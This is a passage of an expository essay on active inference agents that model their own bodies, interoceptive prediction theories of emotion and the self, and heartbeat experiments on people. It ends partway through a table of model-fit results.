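# Active inference agents that model and regulate their own bodies, and whether they could feel

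## Bodily regulation, prediction and active inference

Active inference is an account of perception and action in which an agent updates its beliefs and acts so that what it senses matches what it predicts. Neuroscientists developed it to describe brains and living bodies. Researchers now also use it to build artificial agents, some of which have a body to regulate.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, a program that must eat, drink and breathe on a six-by-six grid. One square holds food and another holds water. The agent's food and water reserves each have a ten-point scale and drop by one point at every step. Oxygen has a six-point scale. The water square submerges the agent, so it loses two points of oxygen per step while drinking and regains one per step on dry land. If any reserve runs out, the agent dies. It always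 knows which square it occupies, but it must estimate how close it is to dying, and from which need, using a noisy reading of each need on a six-grade scale. In the basic version of the program, each reading is right 65% of the time.

Researchers who share most of their premises disagree about whether such an agent could feel anything. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town and one of the program's two senior authors, argues with Grimbly and colleagues in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) that agents of this general design "may plausibly be said to feel something". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who helped to create the theory of bodily prediction behind agents like this one, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being alive and that real artificial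 consciousness is unlikely along current lines of development.

Both also use the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness, by which a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There probably is for a bat, but probably not for a stone. Intelligence is a separate matter, and Seth uses a borrowed definition of it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An ant that learns its way home across a desert shows intelligence. Whether it feels anything as it walks is a further question, as it is for a program that keeps itself supplied with oxygen. Solms and colleagues also claim that the most basic form of consciousness is affect, which consists of feelings such as hunger, pain or relief that have a valence (they are good or bad for whoever has them).

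### Sensing and regulating a body

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as the level of glucose in the blood. The brain can use these signals without the person noticing them. Homeostasis means keeping a bodily variable within viable bounds by correcting deviations. For example, human core temperature settles between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C, and an overheated person sweats until it comes back down. Allostasis means predicting what the body will need and adjusting in advance, which can involve changing the variable's set point. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting.

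Much ordinary behaviour is allostatic. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, point out that animals eat before their blood sugar falls dangerously low. A meal takes minutes or hours to change blood glucose, so an animal that corrected errors only as they appeared would always be late. To eat at the right time, an animal needs some way of predicting what eating will do.

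### Predictions, errors and precision

In active inference, that knowledge takes the form of a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states cause sensations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a heat source, where the temperature of the source is the hidden state and the warmth on the skin is the observation. Parts of the agent's own body count as hidden states too. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a model in which a burger predicts a certain sight and taste, an opportunity to grasp, and, much later, more glucose in the blood. Such a model lets an animal regulate a variable it can only influence slowly, like blood glucose, through things it can control quickly, like whether there is food in its mouth.

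The gridworld agent's model is a set of tables containing the probability of each reading at each true level of need, the effect of each action on the agent's position and body, and a starting belief. The programmers supply the map and the body's dynamics, and the agent learns only how its readings relate to its needs. At each step, it predicts its current levels of need from its last belief and action. It then weights each possible level by how likely that level makes the new reading. The result is a new belief, a term that here means a probability distribution and doesn't imply conscious thought.

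Prediction error is the mismatch between what the model predicts and the signal it receives. The weight an error should get depends on its precision, meaning the confidence or reliability assigned to a signal, belief or plan. Statisticians define precision as the inverse of variance, while Grimbly and colleagues use a slightly different definition, the probability that a body reading is correct. In both cases, higher precision gives a signal more influence. For example, if an agent has been on dry land for a long time, a single reading of near-suffocation from an unreliable sensor should hardly change its belief.

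An agent can reduce prediction error by revising its prediction, which is perception, or by acting on the world or its body to change what it senses. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, apply this to low blood sugar. The brain can update its estimate of blood sugar, trigger a reflex that releases stored glucose (homeostasis), or have the person cook and eat a meal (allostasis). On their account, the response depends on precision. A low-level bodily error with high precision drives the reflex, but if the brain lowers that precision, deeper expectations about how the person will behave can guide action instead.

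Seth and Friston also distinguish prediction used to gain information (epistemic inference) from prediction used for control (instrumental inference). An eye movement that checks whether a shape is a face is epistemic. Regulating blood pressure mostly requires instrumental inference, because pushing it to a dangerous level to see whether it recovers could harm the body.

### The two free energies

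Variational free energy puts a number on how badly an agent's beliefs fit its model and its current sensations. In the arrangement found in the glossary of *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), it is

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s) \parallel P(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln P(o \mid s)\big]$$

Here *o* is what the agent observes and *s* is a hidden state, such as its true oxygen level. The belief *q(s)* gives a probability to each possible level. The prior *P(s)* is the model's probability for each level before the observation, and *P(o | s)* is the probability of the observation if the level were *s*. 𝔼<sub>*q(s)*</sub> is an average over the possible levels, weighted by the agent's belief in each, and ln is the natural logarithm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they match and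 positive otherwise.

The formula takes complexity, which is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and subtracts accuracy, which is how well the belief accounts for the observation. A belief scores badly if it ignores the observation, or if it explains the observation perfectly by supposing something the prior makes very unlikely.

The same quantity can also take this form:

$$F = -\ln P(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s) \parallel P(s \mid o)\big]$$

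The term −ln *P(o)* is called surprise, and it is larger for observations the model makes less probable. Da Costa and colleagues caution that this is an information-theory term and that the agent need not experience any surprise. *P(s | o)* is the exact belief that Bayes's rule would give. Since a divergence cannot be negative, *F* is never less than the surprise, so it is an upper bound. The bound is useful because calculating surprise directly requires a sum over every possible hidden state. The gridworld body has only 11 × 11 × 7 = 847 combinations of levels, few enough to add up, but a realistic model of a living body would have far too many. Calculating *F* requires only the belief and the model.

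This version of the formula also shows why perception is not enough to keep an agent alive. Revising the belief reduces the divergence but does not change the surprise. To lower the surprise, the agent has to act to get a different observation.

Simple reflexes can work on variational free energy alone, by bringing sensations back to a set point written into the prior. Planning needs a score for observations that have not happened yet. That score is expected free energy, which Grimbly and colleagues write as

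$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi) \parallel P_C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[\,H(P(o \mid s))\,\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

In active inference, a policy *π* is a sequence of actions. *Q(o | π)* is the probability distribution over observations that the agent predicts if it follows that sequence, and *P<sub>C</sub>(o)* is the distribution that it prefers. Risk is the gap between these distributions. *Q(s | π)* is the predicted distribution over hidden states, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects to reach. The gridworld agent scores every possible three-step plan. Lower risk and ambiguity give a plan a lower score, which makes the agent more likely to choose it.

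van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, illustrate the ambiguity term with a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, and once the agent enters an arm it cannot leave. At one other location a cue reveals which arm is correct, while anywhere else the cue reads left or right at random. Observations at the cue location therefore carry little ambiguity, and a plan that stops there first gets credit for it. The agent seeks information without any separate instruction to be curious.

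According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), variational free energy is a bound on surprise, but expected free energy, despite the shared name, is not a bound. Some programs in this literature use only part of expected free energy to score plans. In an earlier version of the gridworld that Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, the experiments ran with information-seeking switched off, so the agent ranked its plans only by preferred outcomes.

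### Preferences in place of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. An active inference agent instead has prior preferences, which are outcomes that its model treats as expected. Being fed is probable under these preferences and starving is improbable, so the agent selects actions that get it fed. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias. Pezzulo and colleagues offer an evolutionary interpretation, in which the expectations an animal inherits encode which states have been good for animals like it.

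A starving agent can correctly estimate that its food reserve is almost gone and still compare its plans against a distribution in which that reserve is full. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep this preference distribution separate from the generative model, which avoids the suggestion that the agent must believe it is well fed.

How much this differs from using rewards is debatable. In the maze example, observing a reward gets a weight of 3, no reward gets 2 and a loss gets 1, which looks much like a reward table. Grimbly and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising expected preference scores plus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. Preferences therefore play the same role as rewards in goal-seeking. The practical difference is that information is valued on the same scale from the start, so the designer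 need not add a bonus for exploring. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) includes a comparison with control as inference, a related approach in which reward instead enters the model through an extra variable that marks behaviour as optimal.

### The Markov blanket and the free energy principle

A Markov blanket is the set of states through which the inside and the outside of a system influence each other. Sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards. Once the state of the blanket is known, the state of the inside gives no further information about the outside. Da Costa and colleagues suggest the skin as the blanket of the human body.

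Solms and colleagues build a blanket into their program by using separate simulators to hold the true condition of the body and the environment. At each step, the simulators and the agent exchange only a short list of observations, which the agent receives, and an action, which it sends back. Only the model is inside this blanket. The simulated body is outside with the food and the water, whereas a real heart and stomach are inside the skin. A blanket does not give a system a sense of self. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* warns that having a blanket does not make internal states "know" that they are internal. For that, the generative model would need "self" as one of its hypotheses.

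According to the free energy principle, which is broader than active inference, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. Da Costa and colleagues require that the system persist, returning to its characteristic states after a disturbance, and that it have a Markov blanket. Seth explains the principle's appeal for biology. A living thing must keep itself within a small range of states, because there are many more ways of being disordered than of being alive. It cannot measure its own disorder directly, but it can act to reduce free energy, which depends on its sensory signals and internal states.

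The free energy principle gives a reason to expect active inference in living things, but it does not specify a mechanism. Da Costa and colleagues separate the principle, which follows from assumptions about what living systems are, from process theories, which are testable hypotheses about how brains carry it out. According to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, variational free energy by itself only measures a dissimilarity, and the biological content comes from homeostasis, which the principle is meant to explain. The principle is nearly optional for the gridworld agent, because its programmers wrote the minimisation of free energy into the code. The agent's survival is therefore no evidence that a cell minimises free energy.

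### From cybernetics to interoception

The emphasis on staying within bounds predates the mathematics of active inference. It comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in machines and animals. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote of "essential variables", quantities that an organism has to keep within limits to survive. In 1970 he and Roger Conant argued that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The generative model that Pezzulo and colleagues use to explain eating before hunger becomes dangerous descends from this idea. A related tradition, perceptual control theory, held that organisms control what they sense. For example, a creature has no direct access to its blood glucose, so it can only hold steady the signal that tracks it.

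Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, linked this account of control to a statistical account of the brain. From 2006 he and his colleagues developed the free energy principle. In active inference, action and perception serve the same objective. Early versions described continuous movement, and later ones added discrete states and planning by expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues combined these into the framework that the gridworld program uses.

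Seth applied the theory to the inside of the body in 2013. Sel (2014), in *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self*, summarises his model, in which the brain predicts the causes of interoceptive signals and reduces the discrepancy between predicted and actual signals by updating the predictions or changing the state of the body. In 2015 Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston published an account that ranges from simple reflexes to goal-directed behaviour. A year later Seth and Friston described how predictions sent down from the brain could act as set points for the reflexes that regulate heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar. They conceded that direct evidence for interoceptive predictions was still lacking. They also proposed that the same predictions give rise to emotion and to the experience of having a body and being a self.

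## How interoceptive prediction is said to produce emotion and the sense of self

According to predictive accounts of perception, what a person sees is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from the eyes. In a 2013 paper, *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self*, Seth proposed that emotions arise in the same way, from the brain's guesses about what is causing the signals from the body. He calls this theory interoceptive inference.

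### From low blood sugar to hunger

Seth illustrates the theory with falling blood sugar. As blood sugar drops towards the edge of the range in which the body can function, the signals reaching the brain stop matching its prediction. The brain gives this error high precision because, at a higher level, it expects the body to stay stable. It then uses the error to revise its expectation about the state of the body. Seth says the person begins to feel hungry at this step, perhaps for something sweet.

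Hunger then creates a further error because it conflicts with what higher levels of the model expect over the long run, since nobody survives staying hungry indefinitely. If food is at hand, the person resolves the conflict by eating. Otherwise, reflexes burn the body's reserves, perhaps while the person looks for food.

Every step in this sequence except the hunger describes control. Replacing "feels hungry" with "registers low blood sugar" would leave the rest of the sequence unchanged. The account adds feeling through a separate assumption that the content of an emotion is the content of the brain's current expectations about the body.

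### Finding out and controlling

In the example, the brain has to estimate blood sugar correctly and also refuse to accept the result. A standard formula shows how these two jobs pull against each other. If the brain's beliefs are bell-shaped probability distributions, its updated expectation μ is a weighted average:

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda_m m + \lambda_x x}{\lambda_m + \lambda_x}$$

Here *m* is the level the brain predicted, *x* is the level its sensors indicate, and the two λs are their precisions. Suppose the brain predicted a normal blood sugar of 5 millimoles per litre and the signals indicate 3. If the signals have three times the precision of the prediction, the new expectation is 3.5, which reflects that blood sugar is low. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the signals, the new expectation is 4.8. This estimate is badly wrong, but it can work well as a set point, because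 it leaves a wide gap between the expected and sensed levels, and a reflex that acts to close the gap will push blood sugar up.

The first calculation is epistemic inference and the second is instrumental inference. The theory requires both, and the hierarchy allows both because lower levels can track the fall while higher levels continue to predict a stable body.

Seth uses the distinction to explain why emotions and visual experiences differ in kind. Visual experience presents objects laid out in space, which suits predictions used to work out what is there. Emotional experience is mainly good or bad, which suits predictions used to regulate the body, because what matters for regulation is whether things are going well. Seth and Friston mention a related idea about why things look solid. To choose an action, the brain has to predict how its sensations would change if it acted, and these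 predictions may make things look like objects. A tomato would look whole because the brain predicts how its far side would look. People can't view their hunger from another side, so it would not seem like an object in this way.

This is a plausible fit between function and feeling, but control alone doesn't seem to account for valence. A driver who keeps her car in the middle of its lane is controlling what she sees, yet the lane looks like a strip of road and doesn't feel good or bad. Seth could answer that lane position matters to the body only indirectly, while blood sugar matters directly. In that case, valence depends on how directly something affects survival, which a theory of prediction has to take from biology. Formal models of valence try to fill this gap with a quantity the agent can compute.

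### Bodily feedback, appraisal and concepts

The idea that emotions come from the body is much older than predictive processing. In the 1880s William James and Carl Lange each proposed that an emotion is the perception of a bodily change. In James's example, a person meets a bear and runs, and the fear is the feeling of the body's response. But the heart races in excitement as well as in fear, so appraisal theories add an evaluation of the situation. In the two-factor theory that Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed in 1962, people interpret their bodily arousal based on what is happening around them.

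Seth and Friston present interoceptive inference as a generalisation of both theories. They propose a hierarchy of predictions, some about heart rate and some about the kind of situation the person is in, with no sharp line between bodily and cognitive stages. In their account, bodily changes and feelings shape each other, whereas James and Lange had the body change first and the feeling follow. When someone blushes, the brain predicts the bodily consequences of embarrassment, and a reflex widens the blood vessels to fulfil the prediction. Signals from the flushed skin then update the prediction. *Listen to your inner body* (2026), which compares predictive neuroscience with traditional East Asian medicine, likewise describes emotion as the brain's best estimate of what is causing bodily fluctuations and what they will lead to.

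Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, shares much of this picture. In 2015 she and W. Kyle Simmons published an anatomical model, which *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* summarises. In this model, areas of cortex that control the internal organs send predictions to the body to maintain allostasis. They send the same predictions to the insula, a folded region of cortex that also receives signals from the body. There the predictions can enter awareness as sensations, so a person who feels her heart pounding is partly feeling a prediction. Any mismatch between the predictions and the body's signals goes back to the controlling areas as prediction error.

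Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives concepts a central role. *Emotion and allostatic control* (Caria and Pezzulo, 2026) explains that, on this theory, the body's current allostatic state appears as "core affect", which is sorted into particular emotions by concepts people absorb from their culture. The same unpleasant agitation can become anger under one concept and anxiety under another, so an infant with no concept of anger could feel bad and agitated without feeling angry. Seth's account of hunger doesn't depend on concepts, although he allows high-level beliefs to shape what a person feels. The disagreement matters for artificial agents because, on Barrett's theory, a program that only tracks food, water and oxygen might have something like core affect but would have no emotions in her sense.

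### Regulating an emotion

If emotions are already part of bodily regulation, regulating them does not seem to be a separate process. Caria and Pezzulo accept this, and treat having an emotion and regulating it as two parts of one loop, with the first closer to perception and the second closer to action.

Caria and Pezzulo then connect two kinds of emotion regulation to the two free energies. Implicit regulation happens without awareness, as when the heart speeds up in a dangerous place. It lowers variational free energy, which depends on how well current beliefs fit present and past signals. Explicit regulation is deliberate, as when someone who is sad smiles in company. It requires comparing possible courses of action, so they link it to expected free energy and to a more complex generative model that can predict the outcomes of actions.

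Caria and Pezzulo also rework the psychologist James Gross's five strategies for regulating emotion. Someone who dreads giving a speech can decline the invitation (situation selection), arrange to speak sitting down (situation modification), look at a friendly face in the audience (attentional deployment), reinterpret the nerves as excitement (cognitive change) or slow their breathing (response modulation). Gross treats these as points along a sequence. Caria and Pezzulo match them to parts of an active inference model and replace the sequence with continuous updating. In their model, for example, declining the invitation is a choice of policy, and looking at a friendly face is a change of precision.

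Their proposal is a theory of regulation more than of feeling. They define affect as a broad underlying state that is often non-conscious, whereas Solms and colleagues consider it the most basic form of consciousness. Two researchers could therefore accept the same active inference model of fear and still disagree about whether it describes anything someone feels.

### From a regulated body to a self

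Seth and Friston doubt that any single process in the brain produces the self. They list several levels of selfhood, which illness or experiments can separate: being and having a body, seeing the world from a point of view, intending and causing actions, being the same person over time, and being someone whom other people perceive. They give interoception its main role at the lowest level, bodily experience, and suggest that it may shape the higher ones.

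The brain has no more direct access to its own body than to the rest of the world, so it has to work out which signals come from the body. One clue is that the body's signals, such as the heartbeat, continue wherever a person goes. Friston's *Am I Self-Conscious?* quotes Matthew Apps and Manos Tsakiris, who argue that the brain treats one's body as whatever is "most likely to be 'me'". Experiments that make people feel that a false hand is their own are relevant to this idea.

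Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, tie the bodily self more closely to regulation. They want to explain why people don't experience their own body as an object in front of them, and why it seems to stay the same over time. The first explanation carries over from emotion, since predictions made for control don't have to depict a thing with a shape and a location. The second comes from what regulation requires. Body temperature must stay within a narrow range, so the brain firmly expects it to and acts to make that expectation true. An experience based on such expectations will seem stable. Tsakiris and the neuroscientist Micah Allen have made a related case that the regulated body is the most stable thing the brain has to predict.

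Stability may not be enough, however, because constant signals, such as the pressure of clothes, tend to drop out of experience. Seth suggests that there may be a "ground state" of consciousness, a formless feeling of simply being alive, on which all other experiences build. If so, the bodily self could always be there but be easy to overlook. The ground state would be difficult to confirm from people's reports, since the feeling is supposed to have no particular content.

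The phrase "beast machine" comes from Descartes, who held that animals were unfeeling mechanisms that breathe, digest and move, while humans also had minds. Seth reverses this view in Nautilus' *We Are Beast Machines*, writing that "we are conscious selves precisely because we are beast machines." In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life's Push Against Entropy*, he extends the claim from the self to all conscious experience, which he says arises from predictive models that originated in the need to stay alive.

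The larger thesis needs more support than the smaller one. It's easy to see how hunger or the feeling of having a body could depend on bodily regulation, but the experience of seeing a red bus has no such obvious link. Seth's argument here is partly evolutionary: brains may have acquired predictive models to regulate the body and later used the same machinery for vision. But a mechanism's origin doesn't settle what it depends on now. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them, but a wing would still work if its feathers gave no warmth.

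### Correlate, cause or constituent

Writers on interoceptive inference make claims of three strengths. The weakest is that certain predictions and certain feelings occur together. A stronger claim is that the predictions cause the feelings, as a virus causes a fever. The strongest is that the predictions constitute the feelings, so that a feeling is nothing more than a prediction, just as the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules.

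Seth and Friston come close to all three in a single paper. They cautiously call deep, high-level expectations "candidates for—or correlates of—conscious experience". They reject one-way causation between body and emotion in favour of a loop in which predictions drive reflexes and the resulting signals revise the predictions. In their conclusion, they describe emotional feelings as the joint content of interoceptive predictions, which is a claim about what feelings consist of.

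Seth's position has also changed over time. In 2013 he wrote that feelings arise from the brain's models, which most readers would take as a causal claim. In 2015 he argued that the content of the brain's interoceptive predictions constitutes the content of the emotion at the same moment. He distinguished this from the effect of expectations on later feelings, as when someone who expects an injection to hurt finds that it does. In his recent paper on artificial consciousness, Seth notes that predictive processing in general leaves open whether the brain's best guesses constitute conscious contents or merely provide the best model of them.

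Most of the other authors use causal language. Seth and Tsakiris write that experiences of selfhood arise because of our nature as beast machines, and Caria and Pezzulo write that emotional states arise from minimising interoceptive prediction errors. Barrett and Simmons's model, as *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* presents it, goes further about bodily sensations, treating them as a combination of the brain's estimate and the incoming signal.

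Even the constitutive claim, at least as Seth made it in 2015, is about the content of feelings. It would explain what makes a feeling one of hunger rather than thirst, but not why there is any feeling at all. Someone could accept the whole account of content and still think that an unconscious system might have states with the same content.

Whether predictions cause emotions or constitute them matters for machines. If a pattern of predictions is all there is to an emotion, a program with the right pattern has the emotion. If the predictions produce feelings only together with something else in a living brain, copying them into a program might produce no feeling. Seth and Friston derive several hypotheses from the theory, including that emotional content should depend on interoceptive predictions and not on prediction errors. Researchers could look for that correlation, and test for causation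 by altering the predictions and asking people how they feel. But it's hard to see what experiment could separate a prediction that immediately causes a feeling from a prediction that is the feeling.

### Whether prediction has to be felt

The argument from regulation to feeling has three steps. To control something, it helps to predict it. The brain controls the body, so it has a predictive model of the body. The contents of consciousness are those of the brain's best predictions, so people feel what their brains predict about their bodies.

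In the first step, Seth says only that prediction is "very useful" for control, which leaves room for control without it. A simple thermostat makes no predictions, and a homeostatic reflex can work the same way. But allostasis involves prediction by definition, and human bodies clearly do it, so this doesn't undermine the argument. The last step is the weak point, because the brain seems to make many predictions about the body that nobody feels.

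*From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) argues against Seth and Tsakiris that instrumental interoceptive inference can't be sufficient for the experience of being a body, because the nervous system keeps regulating the body in advance during dreamless sleep, when that experience is absent. A similar problem arises in waking life. People usually feel nothing when their blood pressure rises as they stand up, and high blood pressure can persist for years without symptoms. Someone standing up is fully awake, so this example can't be dismissed as a case where consciousness as a whole has shut down, as dreamless sleep might be.

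Seth limits his thesis to conscious perception and leaves out mere sensitivity to the world and the body. The theory is therefore consistent with unconscious regulation, but it explains what bodily feelings are like without explaining which bodily states become feelings. Seth and Friston list what determines "the conscious status of interoceptive predictions" as an open question. They tentatively suggest that the conscious predictions are the ones high in the hierarchy, which aren't tied to a single sense and so can guide either reflexes or movement.

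*From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* divides instrumental interoceptive inference into conscious and unconscious forms, and suggests that the conscious form might need two additional things. One is the ability to adjust the precision of bodily errors in real time to suit the context. The other is a self-model with temporal and counterfactual depth, meaning that it represents how the body will be later and how it would be if the person acted differently. For example, during sleep the body can handle a small fall in blood sugar by releasing stored glucose. An awake, hungry person with a train to catch has to weigh eating against catching the train, which requires predicting how she'll feel in two hours with and without lunch.

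This proposal fits much of ordinary experience. People feel hunger, thirst and breathlessness, and they can do something about each by changing their behaviour. They can do much less about their blood pressure from moment to moment. Breathing is a particularly good example because it mostly goes unnoticed, although anyone can take control of it, and becomes intensely unpleasant when air runs short.

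The idea of depth comes from outside the study of bodily feeling. *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, which compares the free energy principle with another theory of consciousness, reports it as a general proposal that conscious experience emerges when a system's model covers the future and the alternatives to what the system did. The paper describes the link between consciousness and interoception as tentative. A chess program that searches many moves ahead has depth but no body, so if depth makes a system conscious, a defender of interoceptive inference has to say why a deep model must be a model of a body that can die. The obvious answer is that a system without such a body would have nothing to feel good or bad about. But that is an argument about valence, and it applies to conscious experience in general only if every experience rests on a feeling of being alive, as Seth suspects.

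## What experiments on people show about interoceptive prediction

Most experiments on interoceptive prediction use the heart because it beats about once a second and an electrocardiogram can time each beat to within milliseconds. Nobody has a comparable way to time a pang of hunger. But only roughly 35% of people seem to perceive their heartbeats accurately at rest, according to Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues (2020) in *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*.

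### Seeing one's own heartbeat

If the brain works out which body is its own partly from interoceptive signals, then changing how a body looks in time with a person's heartbeat should make that body feel more like theirs. Experiments that test this build on the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter hides the participant's real hand, puts a rubber hand in view and strokes both at the same time. Many participants begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. They also judge their real hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is, and may show a stress response in their skin when someone threatens the rubber hand.

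In 2013 Keisuke Suzuki, Seth and colleagues replaced the strokes with a visual signal of the heartbeat. Participants saw a virtual hand that changed colour either in time with their heart or out of time with it. The illusion was stronger when the colour changes matched the heartbeat, as measured by participants' reports and their judgements of where their hand was. The same year, Jane Aspell, Olaf Blanke and colleagues published a full-body version with a flashing outline around a video image of the participant. People identified with the image more when the flashes kept time with their heart. Heydrich, Aspell and colleagues recorded brain activity during this illusion and found that it also changed how the somatosensory cortex processes touch (*Cardio-visual full body illusion alters bodily self-consciousness and tactile processing*, 2018).

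The effect doesn't extend to every part of the body. *Not That Heart-Stopping After All* (2016) paired faces with visual signals timed to the heartbeat, and the timing did not make people more likely to see a face as their own. A related early study reported that people who were poor at perceiving their heartbeats had a stronger rubber hand illusion, which would make sense if weak signals from inside the body gave vision more influence. Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida note in *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion* (2024) that later attempts failed to replicate this, and they found no association either.

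The original timing effect is hard to explain by participants giving the answers they think the experimenter wants, because few people can feel their heartbeats at rest, so few can tell which flashes match. But the effect doesn't require prediction, since a brain that only grouped together whatever happens at the same moment would produce the same illusion.

### Brain responses to heartbeats

Brain recordings can detect the processing of heartbeats that people don't notice. Researchers record electrical activity at the scalp, align the recording with each heartbeat and average over many beats. The result is the heartbeat-evoked potential, a small wave that usually appears 200 to 600 milliseconds after the tall spike in the electrocardiogram.

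Some researchers treat the size of this wave as a measure of prediction error weighted by precision. Testing that would require making heartbeats more or less expected while holding attention and arousal steady. Most studies have varied attention or arousal instead. Di Bernardi Luft and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Aroused with heart*, put people into states of high and low arousal and found a larger wave during high arousal. *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal* (2025) links the wave to emotional arousal while people let their minds wander, and lists earlier studies in which the wave differed with pain, food deprivation and the stress hormone cortisol. According to *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* (2023), the wave also shrinks as sleep deepens and grows again in REM sleep.

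Attention also affects the wave. In *Attention, in and Out* (2017), 50 volunteers performed a heartbeat detection task, and the wave was larger when they attended to their hearts than when they attended to something outside the body. The 2023 review describes a study with the opposite result, in which the wave was larger when people listened to white noise than when they concentrated on their hearts. But that larger wave appeared later, more than half a second after the beat.

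*I sync, therefore I am*, a 2026 review that draws on a meta-analysis, clarifies some of this by dividing the wave into two parts. The part between 100 and 250 milliseconds grows with bodily arousal, and the part between 250 and 500 milliseconds grows with attention to the body. Neither result isolates prediction error.

A defender of the theory can reply that attending to the body amounts to raising the precision of its signals. *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder* (2022) interprets the attention effects this way. But precision can be used after the fact to explain either a larger wave or a smaller one. *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* (2023) proposes a stricter test for brain responses in general. Under predictive coding, higher precision should make a response larger, but also make it start sooner and oscillate faster. By the same reasoning,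 if attention enlarges the wave that follows a heartbeat without speeding it up, precision is probably the wrong explanation.

### What heartbeat tasks measure

The most common test of interoception asks people to count their heartbeats silently for a set time, without taking their pulse. The usual score is

$$1 - \frac{|\text{recorded beats} - \text{counted beats}|}{\text{recorded beats}}$$

Someone who cannot feel their heartbeats but knows that hearts beat about 65 times a minute can score 0.93 if theirs beats 70 times. A high score therefore does not show that a person felt their heartbeats.

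Smith and colleagues asked people to tap a key for 60 seconds whenever they felt a heartbeat. When guessing was allowed, the healthy participants tapped 68 times on average while their hearts beat 67 times, and scored 0.69 on the counting formula. When told to tap only if they felt a beat, they tapped 19 times on average and scored 0.28. Their hearts beat at almost the same rate both times, so most of the earlier taps must have been guesses.

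*Interoception* (2023), a review of the field, criticizes researchers for relying on poor measures, and this criticism applies to studies that use the heartbeat-counting score to support predictive theories. In *Interoceptive accuracy moderates the response to a glucose load* (2019), for example, people had a sugary drink, and their counting accuracy was related to changes in their anxiety but not in their depression or tiredness. This could mean that people who sense their bodies well respond differently to a change in blood sugar, but the study acknowledges that participants may have based their counts on beliefs about their heart rate.

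In other tasks, people judge whether a series of tones or lights coincides with their heartbeat. Knowing their heart rate doesn't help them do this, but a low score could reflect trouble comparing an internal signal with an external one. Newer tasks directly measure people's beliefs about their heart rate. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* (2026) tested one of these in three experiments. Scores correlated with heartbeat counting under the original instructions, but not when people were told to count only the beats they felt. They also did not correlate with scores on a heartbeat discrimination task. This would be expected if the original counting task mostly measures how well people estimate their heart rate.

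### Fitting a predictive model to patients

Several theorists have suggested that anxiety, depression and other disorders involve faulty interoceptive inference. The brain might hold its prior beliefs about the body too firmly, or give the body's signals too little precision. Either fault would keep the brain from noticing changes in the body. Smith and colleagues tried to distinguish the two faults by fitting a simplified active inference model to data from the tapping task.

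The analysis included 434 people, of whom 52 were healthy and 382 had depression, anxiety, both, a substance use disorder or an eating disorder. Everyone did the task with guessing, without guessing, and without guessing while holding a deep breath, which makes the heartbeat easier to feel. As a control, they also tapped along to tones.

The model splits the time between heartbeats in half. In the half after a beat, the person receives a "heart contracting" signal, and in the half before the next beat a "heart relaxing" signal. Let *p* be the person's prior probability that a heartbeat is present, and *r* the probability that the signal correctly indicates whether one is. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the person believes a heartbeat is present, and the model assumes that they tap with that probability:

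$$\ln\frac{P(\text{tap})}{1-P(\text{tap})} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \pm \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The sign is plus after a beat and minus before one. If *r* is 0.5, the signal is useless and the person taps equally often in both halves. Smith and colleagues measured precision as the distance of *r* from 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. By this measure, people who reliably tap just before each beat also count as precise.

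| Condition | Precision, healthy group | Precision, range across patient groups | Prior *p*, healthy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing allowed | 0.04 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.44 |
| No guessing | 0.04 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.15 |
| Breath-hold, no guessing | 0.07 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.18 |
| Tones | 0.18 | 0.12–0.21 | 0.50 |

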